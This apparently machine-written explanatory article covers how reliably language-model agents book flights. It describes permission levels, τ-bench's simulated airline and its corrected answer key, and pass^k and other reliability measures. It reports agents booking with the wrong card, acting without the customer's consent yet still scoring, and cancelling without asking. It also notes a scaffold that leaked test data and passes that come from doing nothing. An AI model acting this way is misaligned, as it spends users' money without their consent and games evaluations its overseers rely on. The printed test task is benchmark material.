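# How reliably language-model agents book flights and do other small administrative tasks with delegated permissions

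## How a booking agent works and what permission it is given

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, run in a loop in which it reads a situation, acts through software and reads the result. Companies market agents for small administrative jobs such as booking a flight, changing a reservation or filling in a form. To do such a job in the user's name, an agent needs delegated permission, which is some of the user's authority, typically a login and a way to pay. This permission makes a booking agent riskier than a chatbot that only suggests flights, because a traveller can ignore a bad suggestion but has to try to get the money back if the agent buys the wrong ticket.

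Agents can already handle an entire flight booking at least some of the time. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 Travelport, which connects airlines to travel sellers, and three partners announced a live transaction in which an AI agent searched for a flight, booked it, paid and obtained the ticket. It was a demonstration, not a public service, and the companies did not disclose the airline, the flight or the price. One success doesn't show how often the same system would fail. To see where failures could come from, it helps to follow one request from start to finish, such as "book the cheapest nonstop to Chicago on Friday, under $300, aisle seat".

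### From a sentence to a ticket

The request does not specify the departure city or whether the traveller is coming back. "Chicago" covers both O'Hare and Midway airports, and it is unclear whether the $300 has to include the seat fee. A reservation system needs all of these details to be exact. *Seeking Value* (Mills, 2026) quotes Travelport's chief technology officer, Andrew Jordan: "It can't drop you in Philly and say, well, we're close." For business travel, a request to book "within company policy" also leaves open whose policy applies and which of its restrictions matter.

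| Step | In the Chicago case | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fill gaps in the request | Ask for the departure city; settle what the $300 covers | Yes |
| Check the calendar | Find the hours when the traveller is free on Friday | Nothing to undo |
| Search | Look up nonstop flights to both airports | Nothing to undo |
| Compare fare rules | Read the terms on seats, bags, changes and refunds | Nothing to undo |
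| Choose | Pick the cheapest flight that meets every condition | Yes, until the order goes in |
| Enter passenger details | Give name, date of birth and contact details | Yes, until the order goes in, though the site may already have the data |
| Decline or add extras | Take the aisle seat; refuse insurance | Yes before payment; afterwards it depends on the seller |
| Pay | Charge the card | Only on the terms of the fare and the law |
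| Check the confirmation | Make sure that a ticket exists for the right day | Nothing to undo |

The agent has to compare fare rules before choosing a ticket, because the lowest advertised fare may not be the lowest price for what the traveller wants. Suppose one airline sells a seat for $240 and charges $35 to choose an aisle, while another sells it for $265 with free seat choice. With an aisle seat, the second ticket is $10 cheaper. An agent that sorts by advertised fare will buy the first ticket and get the task wrong, even though it stays under $300.

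Prices also change while the agent is working. Duffel, a company that gives programmers access to airline bookings, describes the booking process in *Getting Started with Flights*. A program sends the origin, destination, date and passengers, and receives a list of offers. Each offer divides the journey into segments, so the program can identify a nonstop flight by its single segment. Offers go stale "fairly quickly" and can then no longer be booked. Duffel therefore tells developers to fetch the chosen offer again, with its current price, before asking the customer for full passenger details and payment. For the Chicago trip, this means checking the $300 limit at least twice, at the search and again just before the purchase.

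Mistakes become expensive once the agent pays, and the best-known American protection may not help. The federal rule in eCFR's *Customer Service Plan* requires airlines either to hold a reservation at the quoted fare without payment or to let the customer cancel without penalty, for at least 24 hours. The rule covers only reservations made a week or more before departure, so it does not help someone who asks on Tuesday for a flight on Friday. AwardWallet's *24-hour cancellation policies for major U.S. airlines* points out that airlines also apply the rule in different ways, so an agent has to read the airline's policy before paying.

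Some airlines will hold space on a flight without any payment, as Duffel's *Holding Orders and Paying Later* describes. If nobody pays by the deadline, the airline releases the seat and the traveller owes nothing. Some offers guarantee the price until a stated time, but without a guarantee the fare can rise before payment. The program gets an error if it tries to pay an out-of-date amount, and a different error if the airline has changed the schedule. An agent with access to holds could reserve the Chicago seat and give the traveller some hours to review it before paying.

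The last step, checking that the booking went through, is easy to skip but shouldn't be. A traveller sees one confirmation, but the airline keeps separate records for the reservation, the ticket, the payment and any extras, and these have to agree, according to Hoyles's *How shopping and paying for travel is changing*, written for the airline association IATA. After a held order is paid for, Duffel's check is to retrieve the order again and see that it no longer awaits payment and now includes an electronic ticket. This is stronger evidence than a page with the word "confirmed" on it. Repairs after this point may need a human. Even where the fare allows a change, the software may be unable to make it, and the customer's side may then have to contact Duffel's support team or the airline, according to Duffel's *Create order*.

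### The agent loop and the two routes to a booking

A model by itself only produces text. A program around it, called the scaffold, supplies its instructions, tools and memory, and carries out its requests. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test set at a simulated airline service desk, uses a simple loop. At each turn the model produces either a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request to a program. Five of the airline tools only read the database, for instance to search for direct flights or fetch a reservation. Six are write actions, which change something, such as booking or cancelling a reservation or changing its flights, passengers or bags.

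In the Chicago case, the model's first output might be a question about the departure city. Once it has the answer, it produces a search call with a destination and a date. The scaffold runs the search and adds the list of flights to the text the model reads on its next turn. This cycle repeats until the payment. The model's only information about the airline's system comes from these results. If it picks the wrong Friday at the start, every later search will return accurate results for the wrong day.

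An agent can book a flight entirely through tool calls. Sabre's *Mindtrip Launches Travel's First All-in-One Agentic AI Flight Booking Experience* (2026) announced one such product, which the travel-planning service Mindtrip launched on 6 May 2026. Skift's *Mindtrip Launches Sabre’s Agentic Flight Booking With In-Chat Checkout* reports that Mindtrip runs the conversation, the reservation company Sabre supplies live flights and booking, and PayPal takes the payment.

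Because tool calls have named fields, a program can reject a date that does not exist or a card that is not on file. But it rejects only what its programmers thought to check. In the simulated airline of Yao and colleagues, a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error, but the number of bags to charge for is left to the agent, which has to work it out from the customer's membership tier and cabin. Labels on tools can also mislead. Glama's directory of tools for agents lists *duffel_create_order* with a warning that it makes a real booking and may take payment. Its machine-readable labels mark it as not read-only, not "destructive" and not "idempotent". A scaffold that asked for approval only before "destructive" actions would therefore let the agent make this purchase without asking. "Not idempotent" means that a repeated call can have a further effect, so an agent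 that retries after a slow response might buy two tickets.

The other method is to control a browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes the company's first general product of this kind for ChatGPT, which used screenshots of a browser window to "see" pages, click buttons and fill in forms. OpenAI has since withdrawn that product. The current replacement, described in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, runs a browser on a remote computer and can keep working after the user closes the conversation.

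Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES* describes a real purchase made through a browser. In October 2025 a reporter used Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity, to buy a ticket on Southwest Airlines' website, where the reporter was already logged in. The agent selected the fare class and flight, entered the reporter's personal details, paused for approval and then completed the purchase. Southwest's confirmation email arrived moments later.

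A browser agent can in principle use any site that a person can, without waiting for anyone to build it a tool, but only if the site allows it. OpenAI warns that websites may block its browser even when the same page opens normally for the user, and United Airlines banned AI agents from booking on travellers' behalf in November 2026, as CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reported. OpenAI advises users to prefer a connected app where one can do the job. Some websites are also starting to combine the two routes by offering tools to an agent inside the browser. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, which covers these tools, cautions that they may expose functions that the visible page does not have.

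### Whose agent it is

Much of the evidence on reliability concerns agents that work for an airline rather than a traveller. The agent in τ-bench, for example, handles customers' requests using the airline's database, a written policy and purpose-built tools. It must also refuse requests that the policy forbids. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks to change a basic economy flight, and the agent has to refuse and propose cancelling and rebooking instead. Hopper, a travel app, sells a similar agent called Assist, which, according to Travel Weekly, rebooks customers by voice or chat after a disruption.

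A traveller's agent has a messier job because it deals with many sellers whose pages weren't written for it, and it has to keep track of one person's preferences and handle their money. Its mistakes also fall on a different party. An airline loses a fee if its agent misreads a fare rule and allows a change to a basic economy ticket, but the traveller pays if their own agent misreads the rule and buys that ticket for a trip they expect to change. Service-desk results therefore apply only partly to the Chicago request. They are evidence of whether a model can follow rules, keep track of details and call the right tool, but they tell us very little about whether it can find the cheapest nonstop across several websites.

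An agent that works for the traveller can also have commercial ties. Perplexity has a partnership with the booking site Expedia, according to Travel Weekly, and flight searches and bookings in Perplexity's Comet go through Expedia unless the user specifies otherwise. A user who asks for the cheapest flight may therefore get the cheapest one on Expedia, even if another site has a lower fare.

### Four levels of permission

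The harm a mistake can do depends on how far the agent may go before a person checks its work. This limit has roughly four settings.

With **look-only** permission, the agent searches and reports and the traveller books, so the worst outcome for the Chicago trip is a poor recommendation. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* described the tool as having this level of permission for flights. It could find them only on public websites that required neither sign-in nor payment.

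In one arrangement, the agent selects the flight and completes the forms, then the traveller takes control to pay. An OpenAI spokesperson told Travel Weekly that the earlier ChatGPT agent worked this way. The traveller can check the form before paying, but it is easier to overlook a wrong date that the agent entered than to type one by mistake.

**Act after a confirmation step.** The agent shows the traveller what it is about to buy and waits for approval. OpenAI's current cloud browser is designed to ask before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. How useful this step is depends on what the traveller sees and on what makes the purchase match it. In the Travelport demonstration, the user approved a specific itinerary and amount, and the payment could not go ahead unless the transaction matched. Any later purchase needed a new approval. In the Southwest purchase, by contrast, the agent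 paused because the reporter had asked it to.

**The agent may act alone within limits.** The traveller sets the conditions in advance and the agent buys when it finds a match, perhaps overnight. eDreams ODIGEO, an online travel company, announced in July 2026 that it was working with Visa to allow AI-initiated transactions "within user-defined parameters". The Chicago request, with its $300 ceiling, could almost serve as such a set of limits, but the agent would have to decide for itself anything the request leaves out.

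A single product can have several levels of autonomy. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index's catalogue of agent products, graded the product across a range of levels. The user could take over, the agent could ask for feedback, and in some cases it could continue without an answer. Checking out a cart still required the user's input. So it makes more sense to ask what permission an agent has for a particular step than what level the whole product has.

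On many sites, an agent needs only a logged-in session to make a purchase. The Southwest reporter never gave Comet a card number, but Comet could use the card saved in the reporter's frequent-flyer account because it was logged in. In August 2026 OpenAI let its cloud browser sign in to websites, which, as Notebookcheck noted, its documentation had ruled out shortly before. The user types the password into a secure form and the model never sees it, but the session stays open for later tasks until it expires. A user can also give an agent access to several accounts at once. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes an extension for tasks that need the user's existing Chrome profile, with its cookies and signed-in sessions.

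An ordinary website login lets an agent browse, read saved details and buy, so a traveller who logs an agent in to see member fares may wrongly believe that it can only look. Only an instruction or a confirmation rule in the scaffold stops it from buying. Sellers can enforce a firmer limit by granting separate permissions for separate acts, as Mastercard's guide for developers, *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, suggests. The guide rates browsing and filling a basket as low risk, reading saved addresses and preferences as medium, and checkout as high. If an agent had permission only to browse, the seller's system would refuse a purchase whatever the model produced.

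### What counts as success, and how often

End-to-end success means that the agent completes the whole task correctly and leaves the user nothing to do beyond any agreed approval. For the Chicago request, the agent must book one valid ticket in the right name for a nonstop flight on the right Friday, with an aisle seat, at the lowest total price that meets these conditions. The user must be charged only once, for less than $300. An agent that hands the task back to the user at payment does not meet this standard.

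To score attempts automatically, Yao and colleagues compare the airline's database at the end of the conversation with the one correct final state, and check that the agent gave the customer any information the task called for. An attempt scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. They acknowledge that an agent can still score 1 if it makes the right change without first getting the customer's explicit consent, even though this breaks the rules. The score also doesn't distinguish an agent that gives up and buys nothing from one that buys a ticket to the wrong city, since both get 0.

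The share of attempts that end correctly is the success rate. It does not show whether an agent that booked a trip correctly once would do so again, and with language models this is a real question, because the wording of both sides of a conversation can vary from run to run. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for it, pass^k ("pass hat k"): the chance that all of k independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. If a task has c successes in n attempts, the estimate for that task is

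C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. In words, it is the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure. An older measure from code generation, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can test ten candidate programs and keep the one that runs. Nobody wants to buy ten tickets and keep the right one. With 6 successes in 8 attempts the two measures move in opposite directions:

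| k | C(6,k) / C(8,k) | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 15/28 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 15/70 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

Counting the groups avoids the bias that comes from raising 0.75 to the fourth power, which gives 0.32. The 0.75 is an estimate from only eight attempts, and powers of an uncertain estimate are too high on average.

Pass^4 also depends on how failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks eight times each. If it succeeds six times on both, pass^4 is 0.21. If it succeeds eight times on one and four times on the other, the success rate is still 0.75, but pass^4 rises to 0.51 because all the failures are on one task. A user could work around those failures more easily by learning which task not to delegate. For someone who wants to book the Chicago ticket once, the relevant figure is the success rate for that kind of task.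 If attempts are independent, the chance that four different trips are all booked correctly is the product of their four success rates, not pass^4.

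## Tests at a simulated airline service desk

Much of the best-documented evidence on booking agents comes from τ-bench, a simulated service desk that Yao and colleagues released in June 2024. Researchers have since used it to test successive generations of models. Some also checked the benchmark's answer key and found that many of its answers were wrong, which changes how the early scores should be interpreted.

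### How the test works

τ-bench has two parts, an online shop and an airline. The airline is a database of 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 American cities and 2,000 reservations, all invented. Neither the agent nor the customer can see the database directly. Besides its five lookup tools and six write actions, the agent has a calculator and a tool that hands the customer over to a human, which makes 13 tools in all. One of the write actions has nothing to do with booking. It sends the customer a travel certificate as compensation.

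The agent also gets a written policy, which fixes the current time at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. A reservation can have at most five passengers, and the customer can pay for it with at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards. The free checked bag allowance ranges from none for a regular member in basic economy to three for a gold member in economy. Each extra bag costs $50. The agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer before any booking or change.

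The software does not enforce most of these rules. According to the policy, it does not check whether a flight change or cancellation is allowed. If the agent requests a forbidden cancellation, the software cancels the reservation anyway.

A second language model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, plays the customer. It follows an instruction, hidden from the agent, that describes who the customer is, what they want and how they behave. It receives the agent's messages but not the tool calls.

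Because the scoring compares the final database with a single correct version, each task must have exactly one right outcome. Yao and colleagues tried to ensure this by hand. They wrote an instruction, watched GPT-4 Turbo attempt the task, fixed any ambiguity that let the customer answer in two ways, and repeated the process. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected the ones the model rarely or never solved.

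The paper prints one airline task in full, and it is close to the Chicago request. The customer wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on 20 May, in economy, no earlier than 11 a.m. and as cheaply as possible, with three bags and no insurance. The customer would like to pay with two travel certificates, and will not volunteer anything the agent doesn't ask about. GPT-4o, playing the agent, collects the basic details and offers two nonstop flights, which leave at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. The customer mentions the 11 a.m. limit only after hearing these options. The agent searches for connecting flights, discards those that leave too early, and offers two evening itineraries at $255 and $261. The customer takes the cheaper one. Since the policy allows only one certificate, the agent applies the larger, worth $250, and puts the remaining $5 on the card the customer names. It enters three free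 bags, asks for approval and books. This attempt scores 1, but it would have scored 0 if the agent had charged the customer's other card or marked one of the bags as paid.

### A change that the policy forbids

Other tasks test whether the agent can refuse a request, such as the one to change a basic economy flight. The agent asks for the customer's ID and the reservation number, then looks up the reservation, which lists the cabin as "basic_economy". The airline's policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, but the tool for changing flights would accept the request anyway. The refusal therefore depends on the model connecting one field in a long database record with one sentence in a long policy while the customer is pressing for the change.

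The agent should instead propose cancelling and rebooking, which is allowed only if the customer booked within the past 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, or the customer has insurance and is cancelling for health or weather reasons. The clock is set to 3 p.m. on 15 May, so a ticket bought on the morning of the 14th misses the 24-hour limit. Before offering to cancel and rebook, the agent has to check when the customer booked, whether they have insurance and why their plans changed.

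An agent can also change a basic economy passenger's flight within the policy by upgrading the ticket first. The policy lets any passenger move to a higher cabin on the same flights by paying the difference, and it allows changes to economy tickets. *SABER*, an audit of the test (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), accepts this solution for a customer who holds a basic economy ticket from Newark to Los Angeles and wants a nonstop flight.

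The paper also describes two ways an agent could get such a request wrong. In one, the agent changes the ticket and then tells the customer, who only wanted a free change, that it cost $100 more. In the other, the agent applies the rule forbidding the change but cancels the reservation without asking the customer, who would have preferred to keep it.

Tasks in which the agent should refuse a request expose a weakness in the scoring. If the customer accepts the refusal and leaves, the database should be unchanged at the end. An agent that crashed on its first turn would also leave it unchanged, and would pass unless the task required it to give the customer some information.

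### What the models of 2024 could do

Yao and colleagues tested twelve models, with at least three attempts at each task and a limit of 30 agent actions per attempt. These are the success rates for some of them:

| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Shop (115 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.2% | 61.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34.7% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.4% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.0% | 21.7% |
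| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.8% | 20.0% |

The best model failed almost two in three airline tasks. The order of the top three models means little, because less than three percentage points separate them and each of the 50 tasks counts for two.

GPT-4o was also inconsistent. Its pass^8 in the shop, the chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. It must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

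Yao and colleagues read through the 40 failures from one GPT-4o attempt at each of the 115 shop tasks. They blamed four on typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions and the other 36 on the agent.

In about 20 of the 36 cases, the agent got a detail wrong, either in a tool call or in what it told the customer. One customer wanted to exchange a desk lamp for a dimmer one, preferably one that runs from a mains adapter. The agent listed two lamps with adapters, one of medium brightness and one of low, and the customer chose the medium one, which was no dimmer than the lamp it would replace. Before making the exchange, the agent described both lamps, including their brightness, and asked the customer to confirm. The customer agreed without comparing the two lamps, so the confirmation step did not prevent the mistake.

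In nine failures the agent made a wrong decision, usually because it had missed a rule. The shop allows one exchange per order, so a customer who wants to exchange two items must exchange them together. In one case GPT-4o exchanged the first item straight away, and the customer could no longer exchange the second.

In the remaining seven failures, the agent finished only part of the job. In one, a customer suspected a mistyped address and wanted to correct it everywhere. The agent looked up both of the customer's orders, and each showed the wrong house number. It corrected the customer's profile and one order, then moved on to the next request. The other order, worth $1,449, was still going to the wrong house. For a traveller, this may be the worst of the three kinds of failure, because everything the agent reports is true and the traveller notices the omission only when something fails to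 arrive.

Yao and colleagues also ran the tasks with the policy deleted from the agent's instructions, which gives some idea of how much the airline's rules matter. In the shop, where the rules are simpler, GPT-4o's score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so it had mostly been relying on common sense. On the airline tasks, its score fell from 33.2% in this run to 10.8%, the same score the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo got with the policy. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost barely a point without the policy, presumably because it had made little use of the rules.

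A model has to read and apply the airline's rules to work out how many bags a silver member may check in basic economy, because common sense is not enough. τ-bench makes the reading easy by giving the model all the rules at the start, whereas a traveller's agent has to find each airline's rules itself.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Airline scores rose slowly after 2024. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 42.4% on the airline tasks over five runs, seven points more than in the original paper, and 60.5% on the shop tasks. Adding helper models that repeated the customer's requests, picked out the relevant rules and suggested tools raised the airline score to 47.2%, but the shop score fell to 58.3%. Much newer models did little better on the airline tasks. Cuadron and colleagues measured 45.3% for GPT-5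 and 51.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The test itself was part of the problem. Mishra and colleagues had people read GPT-4o's conversations and found that the agent broke rules, misunderstood requests and gave incomplete answers. They also found that the simulated customer drifted from its own instruction, typically late in a long conversation, so an agent could do everything the customer asked and still fail.

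Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine tests, including the airline tasks, for a total of 21,730 attempts. By reading the logs, they found that one scaffold written for the airline tasks leaked test data to the agent, and they threw out its results. They also found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card.

Cuadron and colleagues then checked every task by hand and corrected the answer key for 24 of the 50 airline tasks. They estimated that errors had capped scores at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and about 92% on the shop tasks. In one task, the key required the agent to send a $150 certificate to a customer with a delayed flight. The policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the reservation, which this customer did not want to do, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Another key charged the customer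 for two bags that should have been free, and a third booked the wrong passengers. Several tasks had more than one right answer, but the key accepted only one.

The 24 corrections vary in seriousness. One removes needless flight searches from the answer key. Their inclusion almost certainly did not lower any agent's score, because searches do not change the database. Another correction is debatable. It concerns a customer who claims that someone at the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone, and the corrected key has the agent look up the reservation and cancel it. But the published policy does not list such a claim among the grounds for cancelling, so a careful agent might well refuse.

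Estimates of how many tasks are faulty also vary. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) compared the corrected tasks with those in τ²-bench, a 2025 successor that added a telephone company. They counted 8 of its 50 airline tasks as invalid, meaning that the correction changed the required actions or substantially rewrote the customer's instruction. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier count of 24, because Cuadron and colleagues maintain that τ²-bench kept the old airline errors. Keren, Calderon and colleagues' stricter definition of an error probably explains some of the difference.

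Vague instructions were even more common than wrong answer keys. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, an instruction might have the customer pay with "the credit card" when two are on file and only one counts as correct. A good agent would ask which card to use, but the simulated customer would have to guess.

Scores rose sharply on τ-Bench Verified, the repaired version of the tasks. GPT-5 went from 45.3% on the original airline tasks to 78.9% on the corrected ones, Claude Sonnet 4 from 51.3% to 72.1%, and Qwen3-Thinking, an open model from China, from 49.3% to 58.5%. This moved GPT-5 from last of the three to first. Some of the increase came from the tasks becoming easier, because the new instructions give the simulated customer more information to pass on to the agent. Real travellers are often as vague as the old instructions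 were.

### Errors that change the booking

Cuadron and colleagues also asked which of an agent's actions decide whether it succeeds. For each attempt, they counted the write actions and compared the total with that of a successful attempt at the same task. They did the same for all other actions, such as searches. Then they fitted a logistic regression, which relates the probability p of success to the two differences:

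log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (difference in write actions) + c × (difference in other actions)

The odds of success are p / (1 − p), and each unit of difference multiplies them by a fixed factor. On the original airline tasks, one write action too many or too few cut the odds by 87% for GPT-5, 91% for Qwen3-Thinking and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4. One lookup too many or too few cut them by only 4%, 11% and 19% respectively, and the effect for GPT-5 was too small to distinguish from chance. If an agent had an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1, one extra or missing write action would lower that chance to about 34% at GPT-5's rate.

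The scoring method helps explain the result. Only write actions can change the database that determines the score, so an extra cancellation will nearly always lose the point, while an extra search never will. The regression also uses only the number of actions, not their contents. If an agent searches for flights on the wrong Friday and books one of them, it has made the right number of write actions, so the method records no deviation. Search errors can still do harm, because many of them carry over into bookings.

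The finding does show that write actions are the place for a check. They make up only 14 to 18% of an agent's steps, so a person could approve every one and be interrupted in about one turn out of six. Cuadron and colleagues built a safeguard, also called SABER, on this idea. Before each write action, a helper model puts the tool call into plain language and asks the customer to approve it. The helper also reminds the agent of the rules that apply at that point. To keep long conversations manageable, it summarises earlier parts and brings back only those relevant to the current request. Neither model needs retraining.

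| Model | Airline, without | Airline, with | Shop, without | Shop, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

These results are averages over three runs on the corrected tasks. The safeguard helped the weakest model most. GPT-5's improvement on the airline tasks was one or two tasks out of 50, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse on the shop tasks with the safeguard. GPT-5 also lost a fraction of a point on the original shop tasks.

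Cuadron and colleagues also tested the reminder and the approval request separately with Qwen3-Thinking. On the corrected airline tasks, the model's score rose from 58.0% to 68.0% with the reminder alone, 68.7% with the approval request alone and 78.7% with both. The reminder, which takes none of the user's time, was therefore enough to produce about half of the combined gain. On the shop tasks, however, either measure alone scored about three points higher than the two together.

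The approval request probably looks more effective here than it would be in practice, because the simulated customer has a written instruction to check each proposal against and never gets bored or distracted. According to the paper, the agent's next action after the customer's reply also runs directly, so if the customer rejects one flight and the agent responds by booking another, the second booking could apparently go through without approval.

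The airline's policy already required the agent to get an explicit yes. With SABER, the program around the model enforces that rule, so the customer no longer has to rely on the model to follow it.

### New tasks for newer models

By 2026 some models were doing so well on the corrected tasks that further improvement was hard to measure. In May of that year, Keren and colleagues generated a new set of tasks called τ^c-bench. Test writers normally invent a story and then work out the tool calls that resolve it, but Keren and colleagues started with the tool calls. A simple statistical model proposed sequences of tools, choosing each tool based on the previous two, and a language model judged whether a realistic request could lead to each sequence. The researchers used these judgments to update the statistical model so that it proposed more plausible sequences. From 2,000 candidates for each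 domain, they selected a varied set, including 50 for the airline, and had a language model write a customer and database records to fit each one.

The researchers tried to exclude impossible tasks. A checking agent received the correct tool calls, shuffled and with some details removed, and had to complete the task in conversation with the customer. Another model then made the tasks harder by making customers vague, pushy or mistaken and by adding decoys to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no seats left. The researchers examined by hand the 15 tasks that none of the tested models could solve, and found that all of them were solvable.

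The drop was steepest for Gemini 3 Flash. On the corrected tasks, across the airline, the shop and the telephone company, it had scored between 0.82 and 0.94, apart from one airline result of 0.72. On the new ones it scored between 0.34 and 0.61. (The paper gives the lower end as 0.28, but that is a pass^3 figure for the airline.) The airline success rates were as follows:

| Agent | Model playing the customer | Corrected tasks | New tasks |
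|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell much less than Gemini 3 Flash's, although the two had tied on the corrected tasks. A high score on the older set evidently did not guarantee that a model could handle unfamiliar combinations of requests. Long tasks and tasks with many write actions were the hardest. Success was 43% lower on the half of the tasks with more write actions than on the other half.

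The new scores do not estimate how often an agent would fail a real customer. Keren and colleagues tried two models for making the tasks harder and chose the one whose versions caused more failures. Choosing the other would have given higher scores. Scores also differ between studies. GPT-5.2 scored only 57% or 58% on the corrected airline tasks, while Cuadron and colleagues had measured 78.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse. The two teams used different reasoning settings and different simulated customers, and either difference could explain much of the gap.

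Models may also have seen public tests in training. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a successor from September 2026, replaced every policy value in the airline and shop domains because a model might otherwise recall the published ones. It tests whether an AI system can build a working service agent from a company's handbooks, emails and call transcripts, and from a simulated client's answers to its questions. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's coding tool, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the evaluation conversations, while agents designed by human experts passed 82.2%. Most of these tasks concern banking, so the figures are not airline scores. But they suggest that a well-built service agent in 2026 could handle about four in five simulated conversations, and that its success depends a good deal on how well its instructions and tools are written.

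### What the service desk leaves out

An agent's score on this kind of test depends partly on which model plays the customer. On the new airline tasks, GPT-5.2 beats Gemini 3 Flash when Gemini plays the customer and loses to it when GPT-5.2 does. It is hard to say whether real customers would be easier or harder to serve. They don't forget why they called, as the simulated ones sometimes do, but they may lose patience or change their minds halfway through.

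The simulated airline is also simpler than a real one. One search returns every direct flight on a route with its seats and prices, and nothing changes while the agent works. The agent doesn't have to read web pages or deal with expired logins. To pay, it enters the ID of a card already in the customer's profile, and the card is never declined. Scoring also relies on a narrow definition of a good trip. The $255 itinerary to Seattle, which counted as correct, left the passenger 30 minutes to change planes in Atlanta. Many travellers would have paid more to avoid that, but an agent would have received no credit for asking about it.

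Skill at one company's tasks may not carry over to another's. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on τ-bench's shop tasks, using feedback on individual actions. The smallest model's score rose from 7.2% to 26.1% on the shop tasks but fell from 32.5% to 19.0% on the airline tasks. The untrained model's airline score is suspiciously high given its shop score, and may partly reflect tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Even so, the result gives little reason to assume that an agent trained on one company's rules will do well with another's.

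The agent in τ-bench works for the airline. Under its policy, it must not offer compensation for a delayed or cancelled flight unless the customer complains and explicitly asks for it. An agent that does not mention compensation unprompted therefore passes, but an agent working for the traveller should ask for it.

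## Running the same task again, and under changed conditions

A booking takes many steps, so small error rates add up. Suppose a trip needs twelve steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance that the whole booking comes out right is 0.98¹², or 78%. If the agent makes a quarter as many errors, getting each step right 99.5% of the time, that chance rises to 94%, and failed bookings fall from about 22 in 100 to 6.

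Neither assumption holds in practice. Errors are not independent, because an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong Friday, carries through every later step. At 98% per step, the chance of a correct booking could be as low as 76%, if no two errors fell in the same booking, or as high as 98%, if all twelve steps always went wrong together. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a similar problem in systems with several agents. Agents that run on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gives the wrong answer. If one copy of a model checks another copy's booking, it will probably miss some of the errors.

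Agents and travellers also repair some errors. An agent can repeat a failed search, and a traveller can correct the date when the agent asks for approval. If repairs removed half of the errors, the effective success rate per step would rise from 98% to 99%, and 89% of bookings would succeed. Multiplying the per-step rates explains why long tasks are hard, but getting a usable success rate requires running the whole task more than once.

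### Two agents with the same average

Two agents can both succeed in half of their attempts and still differ in consistency. One might always succeed on half of its tasks and always fail on the rest, while the other has a 50% chance on every attempt, whether or not it succeeded at the same task before. The first agent's pass^8, the average chance of succeeding at a task in all eight of eight attempts, is 0.5. The second agent's is 0.5⁸, or about 0.004.

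In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured where real agents fall between these extremes and how changed conditions affect them. The Princeton University group released the study in February 2026 and revised it for that year's ICML, a machine-learning conference. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026. Each model attempted the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had no known faults and the 165 questions of GAIA, a test in which the agent browses the web, reads files and runs code to find a short answer.

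The protocol calls for five runs of each task. Where a model allowed it, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in its output. The remaining variation came from sources such as hardware rounding and server load. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each request, made some tool calls fail, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

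The researchers took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries in which failures can kill people:

- Consistency is how alike repeated runs turn out.
- Robustness is how much of its success rate an agent keeps when conditions change.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
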